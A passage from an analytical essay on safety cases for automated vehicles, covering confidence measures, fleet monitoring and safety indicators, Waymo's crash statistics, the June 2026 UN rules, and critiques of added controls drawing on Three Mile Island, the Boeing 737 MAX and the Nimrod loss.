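| Context | Stronger wind than expected drains the battery |
| Validity of evidence | The tests for the maximum wind speed included no turbulence |
| Requirements | Nobody required the diagnostics to check the communications system |
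| Structure | A short circuit damages the transmitter and there is no backup |
| Adversarial action | Somebody jams the radio link on purpose |
| Uncertainty | An unforeseen phenomenon makes the drone misidentify an obstacle |

The list is useful as a set of prompts, since software engineers might never think of jamming, or security specialists of turbulence. But six arguments are a small sample, and the taxonomy does not show which kinds of doubt most often turn out to be justified. Gohar and colleagues also warn that a fixed list may keep people from thinking of new problems. The last example in the table, "an unforeseen phenomenon", shows how hard that is to avoid, because it is close to "Unless it doesn't work".

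Chen and colleagues at the University of Warwick applied Assurance 2.0 to AV2.0, a driving system from the British company Wayve in which a single neural network does all the driving tasks. One of the researchers works for Wayve. The team wanted a template to cover every relevant safety argument and built it in three levels. The first divides the work into requirements, testing and the period after deployment. The second divides those phases into 15 stages, and the third covers the people, machines, materials, methods and environment of each stage. Each of these five factors also needs a claim about how well it was measured, so a full case has at least 150 parts. The team uses spreadsheets because a diagram of that size would be unmanageable.

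The published worksheets show that much of such a case can concern the process rather than the car. The evidence that suitable people did the testing is their CVs, backed by a report that checks each person's qualifications and experience. The evidence for monitoring after deployment is a set of documented methods, backed by audit reports. This evidence is useful, but a test manager with an excellent CV may still oversee a test that misses the red X. The framework has a place for defeaters, but the worksheets list only claims and evidence, with no objections. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of confidence are qualitative and insufficient for complex evidence.

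Their template also cannot guarantee the completeness they want. It can show that someone has filled in every box, but the boxes come from existing standards and a checklist that manufacturers use for quality control, so a hazard that fits none of them could go unnoticed.

### Objections to putting numbers on confidence

The simplest measure of confidence is the number of defeaters that the engineers have resolved. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes scoring three resolved defeaters out of five as 3|5. Herd and Burton point out that this score does not mean the claim is 60% likely to be true. A team can also easily inflate the score by adding five trivial defeaters and resolving them all, which raises it from 3|5 to 8|10 without making the car any safer.

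More elaborate methods have problems too. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposals in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). They objected that supporters usually gave an example in which the calculation produced a plausible answer, but seldom tested whether it generally did. They presented counterexamples in which the techniques gave implausible results.

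Suppose a safety case covers ten hazards, and a method averages the confidence in the control for each one. If nine controls score 99% and the tenth scores zero because nobody has tested it, the average is still 89%. A reviewer who saw only that average might approve a car with no working protection against one of the hazards.

Subjective logic avoids that mistake in the 99.5% example because it multiplies, but it has other oddities. When an analyst discounts a test result, disbelief in the source has the same effect as uncertainty about it. A supplier who knows that 1% of the data is unrepresentative therefore gets the same result as one who has never checked that 1%. An analyst with no trust in the data would get an estimate of 50%, which comes from splitting the uncertainty in half and not from anything about the car. The final interval in the example is as wide as one from only about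 131 tests, so the formulas discard most of the information in the other 39,869.

Herd and Burton call their work preliminary and say that empirical study is needed to test how well these distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. A regulator should therefore treat the 96.3% as a sign that the evidence is too thin for the claim, not as a measured limit on the model's performance.

Another reply is that such numbers can be useful for comparison even if they are wrong in absolute terms. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes this view of the figures that Assurance 2.0 produces, but leaves open whether they are worth the effort. It also mentions a study of 19 practitioners in which at most two named Assurance 2.0 as a way of gaining confidence, so there is little experience to judge by.

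Comparisons between doubts also depend on the analyst's choices. If the analyst enters the supplier's 99.5% in the example as a belief of 0.995 with no uncertainty, the estimate is 99.0% and the lower bound is about 97.2%. The model still misses the target, so that conclusion is fairly robust. But the doubt about the supplier's figure now matters about as much as the doubt about the labels, where before it mattered twice as much. A manager using the same evidence to decide which doubt to spend money on would therefore see a different ranking.

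### Doubts that nobody has thought of

An argument may have no known unanswered defeaters only because nobody looked hard for them, and the team that searches least will reach that point first. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which people leave out serious doubts or add many minor ones to make the case look robust.

A record of the search for defeaters makes a poor search easier to detect. It should include who searched, what they know about the subject, which methods they used and which objections they dismissed. If outside reviewers find ten serious doubts in a week after the company's own engineers found two in a year, the company's search was probably poor. Even a thorough search will miss some doubts.

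The safety case can also include a claim about what happens when its own assumptions fail. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, divide the argument into a "sufficiency" claim, that the system is safe if the assumptions hold, and a "resilience" claim, that it is still safe if they do not. The overall probability of safe behaviour is:

P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) × P(safe if they hold) + P(assumptions fail) × P(safe if they fail)

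In one example, a car has to recognise roadworks signs, and one assumption is that the camera is working within its normal range. The resilience claim is that the car will notice when an assumption no longer holds and switch the function off. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the assumptions hold 99% of the time and that the system then behaves safely in 99.5% of cases. If the system is always unsafe when an assumption fails, it is unsafe in about 1.5% of all cases. If it detects four in five of those failures and switches off safely, the figure falls to about 0.7%.

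This is a good reply because the engineers do not have to foresee why an assumption will fail, as long as the car can detect that it has. A camera check that detects images unlike the training data might respond to smoke, a cracked lens or a cause nobody has imagined. But some failures leave the image looking normal, such as when the network fails to recognise a new design of sign in a sharp image. The four-in-five figure is also hard to support, because engineers can only test the check on problems that somebody has thought of. They could get a fairer estimate if a separate team chose the test conditions and kept them secret from the check's designers.

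## Arguing from monitoring and evidence gathered in operation

A car can check some of its safety case's assumptions while it drives, and the company that runs it can check many more by monitoring a whole fleet over months. Burton and McDermid want companies to practise continuous assurance, which means testing the safety case for as long as the cars are in use, because the software, the roads and people's behaviour keep changing after release. A 2015 paper by Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed a similar idea, the dynamic safety case.

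On this view, the evidence a company has at release supports a prediction about each control. The company decides in advance which observations would prove the prediction wrong, watches for them, and changes the system or the argument if they appear.

### Three nested loops

Burton and McDermid base their model on self-adaptive software, in which one program does the task while another monitors and adjusts it. They repeat this arrangement in the vehicle, the company and the regulator.

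| Loop | Observations | Decision | Possible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic safety management, in the vehicle | The state of the car and its surroundings | Is the risk tolerable right now? | Speed, available functions, a handover to a person |
| Continuous assurance, in the company | Road conditions, interventions by people and monitors, the health of components | Do the claims in the safety case still hold? | Software, permitted roads and weather, maintenance, further tests, the safety case |
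| Continuous regulation, by the authority | Gaps between predicted and actual risk, causes of accidents, fleet figures, public attitudes | Do the rules still keep the risk tolerable? | Approvals, reporting duties, standards |

Suppose automated cars start driving past red Xs on the motorway. A car might slow down within seconds if the traffic around it behaves oddly. The company might notice a few weeks later that a software update started the problem, and keep its cars off those motorways until engineers have fixed it. The regulator can compare manufacturers. If only one company's cars pass red Xs, the regulator works with that company on its evidence. If every make does it, the specification is probably at fault and the regulator revises the rules. Burton and McDermid base this division of roles between car, company and regulator on a 2022 proposal from the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation,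 a British government body.

Each loop has to distinguish a real change in risk from a temporary fluctuation. Accident counts are a poor way to do this because serious accidents are rare. Burton and McDermid mention a target of one hazardous event per ten million hours. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving ten hours a day needs about 11 months to cover ten million hours, so a fleet three times worse than the target would have only about three events in that time. The company needs measurements that respond sooner to changes in risk. Even these may not be quick enough if the system passes a tipping point and its behaviour changes abruptly. In 2023, Burton and McDermid knew of no public data on carmakers doing this kind of monitoring and feedback.

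### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, ties such measurements to the safety case. Under the standard, a safety performance indicator is a measurement attached to a particular claim, with a threshold that shows the claim to be false if crossed. For example, the number of times a car brakes hard per thousand miles is an indicator only if the safety case includes a claim about hard braking and the number that would refute it.

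A company might claim that its robotaxis detect when they have left their operational design domain because the rain is too heavy, and that they miss no more than one such exit in 1,000 (an invented figure). A car that does not detect the exit will not record a miss, so the company has to compare the cars' logs with an independent source, such as weather radar.

If the fleet runs into excessive rain 20,000 times a month, the claim allows an average of 20 misses a month. An alarm set at 21 would go off in nearly half of all months if the true rate were exactly one in 1,000. An alarm set at 32 would go off by chance in fewer than one month in 100, and would still detect a doubling of the miss rate in about nine months out of ten. A company whose fleet ran into such rain a tenth as often would have to set its alarm at seven to keep false alarms as rare, and would then detect a doubling in only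 about one month in nine. These figures assume that misses are independent, but one storm could affect 50 cars at once, so the company should also count storms.

Once the count crosses the threshold, the company can no longer rely on the claim. It might take its cars off the road whenever heavy rain is forecast while engineers look for the cause. It also needs an indicator for the opposite error, such as cars stopping in live lanes during a drizzle.

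An indicator like this is better evidence about a control than the accident rate because it measures how well the control does its job. But it only tests a claim that somebody has written down. A crash while every indicator is within its limits suggests that the safety case is missing a claim or that one of the measurements is poor.

The European Commission uses the term more broadly, for any measure of safety in operation. It distinguishes lagging indicators, such as injuries, from leading ones, such as near misses. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a Commission presentation from October 2026 that reported tests of candidate measures on recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that the measure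 ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving, so guessing would score 0.5.

Those scores are respectable, but normal driving is so much more common than crashing that most alarms from either measure could still be false. The test also does not show whether a fleet with more close calls this month will have more crashes next month, which a company needs to know before it treats close calls as a warning.

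### The problem with run-time monitors

If engineers can specify the conditions in which a monitor inside the car should intervene, they could have built the main driving system to handle those conditions. If they cannot, it is unclear how the monitor would recognise them. Engineers who have never thought about red Xs will leave them out of both the driving system and the monitor. Burton and McDermid conclude that a monitor built from a list of known dangers makes a car robust but not resilient.

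Their main answer is to build the monitor on a fundamentally different model of the world, so that it can draw conclusions the driving system cannot. Suppose the driving system looks for lanes, signs and obstacles, while the monitor only tracks how other vehicles move. In heavy traffic, the monitor can flag a lane that all other vehicles have left, even if its model doesn't include lane closures. At three in the morning, an empty lane isn't evidence of a closure, so this monitor would miss some closures.

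Burton and McDermid also suggest giving the two systems different goals. The driving system's goal is to complete the journey efficiently, while the monitor's is to restrict what the driving system may do whenever the risk is too high. They also consider machine learning promising, because a model trained on past performance could predict when the driving system is becoming unreliable without engineers having to list the conditions. The model's predictions would still depend on which failures were in its training data.

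A human supervisor is also a monitor, with a much broader model of the world than an automatic one. To override the car effectively, the supervisor needs enough time, information that does not come from the car, an understanding of the car's limits, and practice. A person and an automatic monitor can also interfere with each other, for example if the monitor brakes while the person is steering around an obstacle. Burton and McDermid therefore recommend limiting automatic adaptation where a person supervises closely, and allowing more of it where close supervision is not possible.

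They doubt that any of these answers fully avoids the problem for complex systems, because people also have to decide what the monitor should treat as dangerous. That seems right, but the difficulty is less severe than it first looks, because a monitor can detect that something is wrong without having to work out how to drive through it, as long as the car has a safe response available. The safety case has to show separately that it does.

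Evidence from operation can help determine how well a monitor works. The company can count how often the monitor intervenes and check recordings of near misses for cases where it should have intervened but did not. If interventions increase, the roads may have changed or the driving system may have got worse, so the increase is worth investigating even if every intervention succeeded.

### Waymo's crash record

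By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, whoever was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
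| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's cars had a lower rate of injury crashes than human drivers, by 93% for crashes involving pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists. The human rates come from police reports and traffic counts for passenger vehicles on similar roads, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers weight them towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

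Waymo plots 95% confidence intervals for these results, and the intervals can be approximated from the crash counts. Waymo had about three crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected at the human benchmark rate. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction is between 85% and 99%. Waymo had about 183 crashes with any injury, compared with an expected 1,024, which gives a reduction of between 79% and 85%. Neither range accounts for error in the human benchmark.

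Most of the doubts concern the human figures. Waymo's researchers increase the benchmark for all injury crashes because an estimated 32% of them are never reported to the police, but that is a national estimate and may be wrong for these cities. Without the correction, the reduction is still about 74%. The researchers also cannot adjust for the time of day, although people crash more late at night. The reduction is much larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Los Angeles (65%), mainly because San Francisco's human benchmark is 2.7 times as high.

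The benchmark includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so it is easier to beat than a sober driver in a new car. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports an insurance study that partly addresses this. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of cars. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles to report on deaths separately.

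Waymo produces this comparison itself, which is a reason for caution, but it publishes the underlying data and its methods have been peer reviewed. The result has also been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that an earlier comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. This is strong evidence that Waymo's service has caused far fewer injuries per mile than other driving in the same areas.

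Waymo's crash record is weaker evidence about the software in its cars today, because Waymo pools data from all its releases to get enough. Suppose the newest release had driven ten million of the pooled miles and had twice the injury rate of the others. It would have added about seven crashes, and the overall reduction would have fallen from 82% to 81%.

The total is even less informative about individual controls. Waymo's cars carry several kinds of sensor, keep to the speed limit, ask remote staff for help, and work only in areas the company has chosen. They also sometimes drive empty, so no occupant can be hurt. The 82% is the combined effect of all these factors, so a safety case could not cite it as evidence that, for example, the remote staff prevent crashes.

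A control can cause harm even when total crashes fall sharply. Front-to-rear collisions fell by only 48%, and Waymo still had 88 of them with a reported injury. If an overcautious braking function had caused 20 of those, the overall reduction would have been 84% without it instead of 82%, and nobody could tell this from the total. Engineers could test for this by replaying recorded journeys with the function switched off, or by releasing a gentler version to a random half of the fleet and comparing the two groups. A crash total also leaves out other harms, such as the streets blocked by stalled Waymo cars during the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

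Waymo accepts much of this. It uses the crash record to check its approval process after the fact and relies on its safety case to decide whether a release is safe enough.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 the United Nations forum for vehicle rules adopted two texts on automated driving. They share a technical foundation but differ in legal force, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it and is for places such as the European Union and Japan, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States and China, and each country decides whether to put it into national law.

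Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In a treaty notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them object.

Both texts put three duties on manufacturers:

- Safety case: The manufacturer has to show, through claims, arguments and evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the case.
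- Safety management system: The manufacturer needs organised processes for managing safety over the system's whole life, and auditors check them. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the draft, these include investigating safety-relevant events and using the lessons to refine the list of hazards.
- In-service monitoring and reporting: The manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles on the road and report to the authorities. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes two classes of reportable event in the draft, critical and significant. The vehicles must also record safety-relevant data.

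Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on these three duties than on fixed tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). Burton and colleagues had asked regulators for something similar in 2021. The duties also give the company's loop and the regulator's loop a legal basis.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, a British paper from September 2026 found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching provision for assessing them, and that some assessment provisions match no requirement. An authority could therefore approve a vehicle that nobody has checked against every requirement. The forum's working party has since submitted a guidance document that covers the structure of the safety case and monitoring after release.

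Japan has raised the further problem that, when a single AI model does the whole driving task, investigators may be unable to reproduce what it did or find the root cause of an accident. This weakens the feedback on which continuous assurance depends. If a company knows that its cars passed 40 red Xs last month but doesn't know why, it can keep them off the motorway, but it will struggle to show that a new version has fixed the fault.

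The manufacturer collects most of the evidence about its own cars, so auditors need access to raw recordings to look for events the company should have reported but did not.

### Learning at the public's risk

If some evidence about a control can come only from use, other people on the road bear the risk that the company is measuring. Pedestrians and other drivers cannot opt out as passengers can, and the woman who died in Tempe had not agreed to take part in a test.

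The usual reply is staged release, which keeps the number of people at risk small until the evidence improves. In the summer of 2026, Waymo described several stages. Its new Hyundai cars drove themselves with a specialist on board. In San Diego, Las Vegas, Tampa and Denver, it was preparing to remove the specialist but carry only employees at first. In Houston, it had begun carrying people from a waiting list in February, and had carried more than 100,000 of them before it opened the service to everyone in August.

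Staging a deployment limits the harm. At the human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a car ten times as dangerous as a human driver would have about four injury crashes in a trial of 100,000 miles, and 377 if the company went straight to ten million. But the company also learns less from a small trial. A car twice as dangerous as a human driver would have no injury crashes in 100,000 miles almost half the time, and proving that deaths are rare takes hundreds of millions of miles. The company therefore has to base its decision to move to the next stage partly on indicators that produce data faster, such as near misses and unnoticed exits from the operational design domain.

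Results from one stage may not carry over to the next. With a specialist on board, the company is testing the car and the specialist together, and the specialist may prevent crashes that would have exposed a fault. The company can reduce this problem by simulating what the car would have done each time the specialist took over. The arrangement also relies on the specialist staying alert, which did not happen in Tempe.

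Waymo also argues that companies should not wait until the technology is perfect. It cites a study in which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used a model to compare releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much safer ones. Earlier release prevented more harm in the model. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers, and early release is partly a test of that assumption.

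Burton and McDermid add that comparing a system's accident rate with that of humans may not be enough to justify it ethically, because people may not accept systematic machine errors in place of human ones. A new system could reduce deaths overall while killing some people who would have been safe among human drivers. Staged release makes that group smaller, but a regulator still has to decide whether the public should accept the risk. Burton and McDermid want safety engineers and ethicists to develop a common language for that decision.

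## The view that added controls and safety cases can give false assurance

Engineers usually try to make a system safer by adding a control, such as a monitor, another barrier or a stage of testing, and then arguing that it works. Several sociologists and political scientists doubt both steps, saying that an added control can itself cause accidents and that a confident safety case can stop people from looking for danger.

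### Accidents that designers cannot remove

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, made the most far-reaching version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He held that some accidents are unavoidable in systems that combine complex interactions with tight coupling. Complex interactions mean that parts affect one another in ways operators do not expect and often cannot see. Tight coupling means that one event leads quickly to the next, so people have little time to step in. Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, gives a university as an example of complexity without tight coupling, because the physicists could keep working if the sociology department collapsed. Nuclear power stations and large aircraft have both properties.

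Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped valves that controlled the cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve also failed, and its indicator light showed the wrong position. Each fault was ordinary, but together they made it hard for the operators to understand what the reactor was doing.

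Designers cannot solve this problem by dismissing each combination of faults as too unlikely. If a billion combinations could each cause a disaster, and each independently has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening in a given year, the chance that at least one happens that year is about 63%.

A safety device is one more part that can interact with the others. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts, and a new part adds another 100. Most of those pairs will never matter, but engineers have to find the ones that do. The backup valves, relief valve and warning lights at Three Mile Island were installed to make the reactor safer, but they played a part in the accident.

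Perrow used "normal" to mean inevitable, not common, and he did not count Chernobyl or the Challenger space shuttle disaster as normal accidents. His theory gives no accident rate, so a regulator cannot use it to work out whether an accident will happen next year or in 10,000 years. It does suggest that some controls are more likely to reduce risk than others. Lowering a car's speed or lengthening the gap to the car ahead loosens the coupling by giving the car more time to react, and it adds no parts, whereas a second computer adds parts without giving the car more time.

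### How redundancy can backfire

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argued that more guards could make the sites less secure, for three reasons:

- Common-cause failure: One weakness can defeat all the guards, for example if a new recruit is working for the attackers.
- Shirking: Each guard may assume that a colleague will deal with a problem.
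- Overcompensation: Managers who feel well protected may take bigger risks.

The same things can happen with cars. Eckhardt and Lee's model shows how shared difficulties can remove most of the benefit of a second sensor. As for shirking, suppose a remote operator working alone notices 90% of the cars in trouble. Two equally careful operators whose mistakes are independent would together miss only 1%. If each relaxes because the other is watching, and notices only 65%, together they miss about 12%, which is more than the 10% that one careful operator misses.

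Overcompensation can be hard to see in test results. A carmaker that adds radar may then let its cars drive in fog. The radar makes each foggy journey safer than cameras alone would, but the cars did not drive in fog before.

Redundant hardware can also bring new dangers. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, points out that an extra engine lets an airliner keep flying when another engine fails, but it can itself explode and endanger the whole aircraft.

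The evidence for Sagan's argument is suggestive. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of the three hypotheses. The simulation shows that the effects could occur, but it does not measure how often they do at real sites. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, argues that a larger force may leave guards feeling less valued, and reports some evidence that this happened at American plants after 2001. Bunn also notes, as Sagan acknowledges, that none of these arguments rules out a substantial benefit from more guards. The arguments are reasons to check for that benefit before assuming it.

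### Reasonable beliefs that turn out to be wrong

Downer describes another kind of accident that careful engineers may be unable to prevent. An "epistemic accident" happens because a belief about the technology is wrong, even though engineers had good reasons to hold it.

Downer's example is Aloha Airlines Flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot strip of its fuselage over Hawaii in April 1988, killing a flight attendant. As a control against large ruptures, metal tear straps divided the aircraft's skin into panels ten inches square, so that a crack would open one panel and release the cabin pressure safely. Boeing allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches and believed inspectors would find any crack long before it grew that big. But tiny cracks along a row of rivets abruptly joined into one longer than 40 inches, and the straps did not contain it.

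Boeing's engineers had tested the design by driving two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section of fuselage, and the skin opened safely, as they had predicted. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice its design life, without producing a major crack. But that fuselage was new, dry and properly bonded, whereas the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and salt water had crept between its poorly bonded sheets of metal. Downer argues that no test can reproduce every condition, so engineers have to judge which conditions matter and may rely on the same mistaken beliefs in making that judgement.

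It is debatable whether this accident was unavoidable. The American investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had flaws that made their skin crack. The general point is stronger than the example, because a test designed around one theory of how something fails can easily miss failures that happen in other ways.

Perrow's normal accidents are unlikely to happen the same way twice, because each depends on a rare coincidence. Epistemic accidents are likely to recur until somebody corrects the mistaken belief behind them, and they are more common with new technology. If engineers are wrong about how a neural network interprets wet roads, every car that uses the network has the same problem. Fleet monitoring is therefore more useful against epistemic accidents than against normal ones.

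### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and, in some conditions, tended to push the nose up when it was already high. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which countered this by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots could reverse the movement with switches, but MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later if the sensor reading stayed high.

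Boeing rated an unwanted activation as a "major" hazard, which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating depended on pilots correcting the movement in time. Boeing followed official guidance that pilots would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

To assess the hazard, Boeing had pilots fly a simulator in which the stabiliser moved as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause this movement. On a real aircraft, the faulty reading would also set off the stall warning, which shakes the captain's control column, and trigger alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The pilots in the simulator therefore had a much simpler problem to diagnose than the crews of the aircraft that crashed.

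In October 2018, mechanics fitted a replacement sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (Los Angeles Times, 2019) reports that the sensor was badly calibrated and read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the other side. On the flight before the accident, the crew countered several nose-down movements before the captain switched off the stabiliser's motor, and they adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. The next crew did not switch off the motor, and all 189 people on board died. In March 2019, a sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX read 59 degrees higher than the other sensor, and 157 people died.

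| Boeing's assumption | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots readily recognise an unwanted stabiliser movement | The crews had a shaking control column and several other alerts to deal with at the same time |
| Pilots immediately correct the forces on the controls | The Lion Air crew countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few |
| Pilots follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser | Neither crew did so at the first movement; the Ethiopian crew apparently switched the motor off later, then on again |
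| Recovery does not take exceptional skill or strength | The Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling on the column to stay level, even with the motor off |

AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) reports that Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said neither crew had behaved as Boeing and the regulator expected. The pilots were the main control against an MCAS error, and the sensor fault that caused the error also made it harder for them to respond. A safety case that treated the sensor and the pilots as independent barriers would have been badly wrong.

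This case is strong evidence that an added function can become a hazard, but weak evidence that such accidents are unforeseeable. A single faulty sensor started the sequence, which is closer to the component failures that Perrow thought engineers could prevent. Boeing could have fed a false sensor reading into the simulator and watched how pilots coped with all the alerts at once. But it used the same assumptions for all its aircraft, and these were consistent with the regulator's guidance, so a reviewer who only checked the assessment against that guidance could have approved it.

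### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a hot-air pipe, in a part of the fuselage that had no fire suppression and was inaccessible to the crew.

The danger came from a series of additions to the aircraft, according to the official inquiry's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. The manufacturers fitted the pipe in about 1969, connected another hot-air system to it in about 1979, and installed permanent in-flight refuelling equipment in about 1989.

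The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. It cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the pipe, and did not tell the ministry how much work remained. The ministry's team later rated the fire hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years.

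Haddon-Cave (2017), the inquiry's author, later told nuclear engineers in a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that military safety cases had produced "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. The people who flew and maintained the Nimrod had no part in writing its safety case, and very few knew it existed. Audits of military safety cases tended to examine the process rather than the substance. He had also seen Goal Structuring Notation diagrams that were yards long, and warned of "a false comfort in complexity".

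Hawkins, defending safety cases, points out that Haddon-Cave blamed the way this one was prepared. Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" when used properly, and he recommended that the ministry keep them but make them shorter and write them in-house, with help from the people who operate the equipment. He wanted to call them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming the equipment was safe.

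That defence is only partly convincing, because the problems went well beyond the Nimrod. Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already described several of them, including unnecessary detail, reliance on outside consultants and audits that followed paper trails. If three organisations can sign off a safety case with 40% of its hazards open, a regulator should not treat their signatures as evidence that the case is sound.

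### Evidence on whether safety cases work

Habli and colleagues found very little serious research on whether safety cases improve safety. The main study they identified was a 2017 NASA report by David Rinehart and colleagues, based on published literature and interviews. It lists seven claims that people make for safety cases, including that they organise information better than conventional methods and improve the allocation of responsibility. Mallory Graydon later turned such claims into testable hypotheses.

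Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018), in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, interviewed nine practitioners and researchers, who rated better communication and more rigorous thinking as the main benefits of safety cases. The interviewees also found large safety cases hard to navigate and keep up to date, and some worried that manufacturers could overlook or omit dangers. These findings are the opinions of nine of the 45 people invited, and the study did not measure whether their systems became safer.

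Habli and colleagues think safety cases very likely have some effect. Writing one uses money that would probably have gone to other safety work, and it can convince the engineers that the exercise was worthwhile. So a safety case that reveals nothing new could still do harm.

Habli and colleagues outline a study that would compare three ways of justifying aircraft software: a safety case in Goal Structuring Notation, a detailed list of hazards and their risks, and the documents required by an existing software standard. They would assess how well engineers understood the software's dangers, then count safety events over five years of use. One hypothesis is that a more rigorous argument would do little to reduce safety events with familiar wheel-braking software but would reduce them in a system that taxis an aircraft autonomously. If so, safety cases may help most with new technology such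 as automated driving. The study would be expensive, and they are unsure whether industry would pay for it.

Until there is better evidence, a developer should not claim that writing a safety case has itself reduced the risk, but can point to changes that resulted from it, such as a hazard that the engineers found and removed.

### What reliable organisations and airlines show

A group of researchers centred on the University of California, Berkeley, looked for the habits that keep serious accidents rare in organisations that do dangerous work, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. British controllers' response to the computer failure of December 2014 fits their account, since the controllers had procedures agreed in advance and were free to limit traffic.

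This research shows that people can run complex, tightly coupled systems for long periods without disaster. It gives weaker evidence about which habits were responsible, because the researchers chose organisations that already had good records. Sagan's study of American nuclear weapons supports both sides. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes him as saying that the military did better than anyone should reasonably have expected, but that its problems reflected "the inherent limits of organizational safety", not incompetence.

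The best reply to the sceptics is that airline accident rates have fallen over many decades while aircraft have come to depend on much more software. This would be hard to explain if added controls usually did more harm than good. Downer cites a 1998 estimate that a passenger would have to take a random flight every day for 19,000 years to have a better-than-even chance of dying in a crash.

Downer does not think tests and calculations can explain airliners' safety record. Regulators expect a safety-critical system on an airliner to fail less than once in a billion hours, and a single system would have to run for 114,000 years to show that. Downer instead attributes the record to how manufacturers work: they change their designs slowly, investigate accidents thoroughly and build on enormous experience. For example, they waited until military aircraft had used electronic flight controls for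 decades before putting them in airliners.

Concorde departed from this pattern with a radically new design and had one fatal crash in about 50,000 flights. One crash is too few to establish a reliable rate, but Concorde's record is much worse than that of conventional airliners.

This limits how much reassurance makers of automated cars can take from aviation. A robotaxi company can collect experience quickly, but some of that experience loses its value each time the company replaces the driving software. A long record can also mislead people when only part of a design changes. The 737 had been in service for nearly 50 years when the MAX arrived, but those years provided no experience of MCAS.

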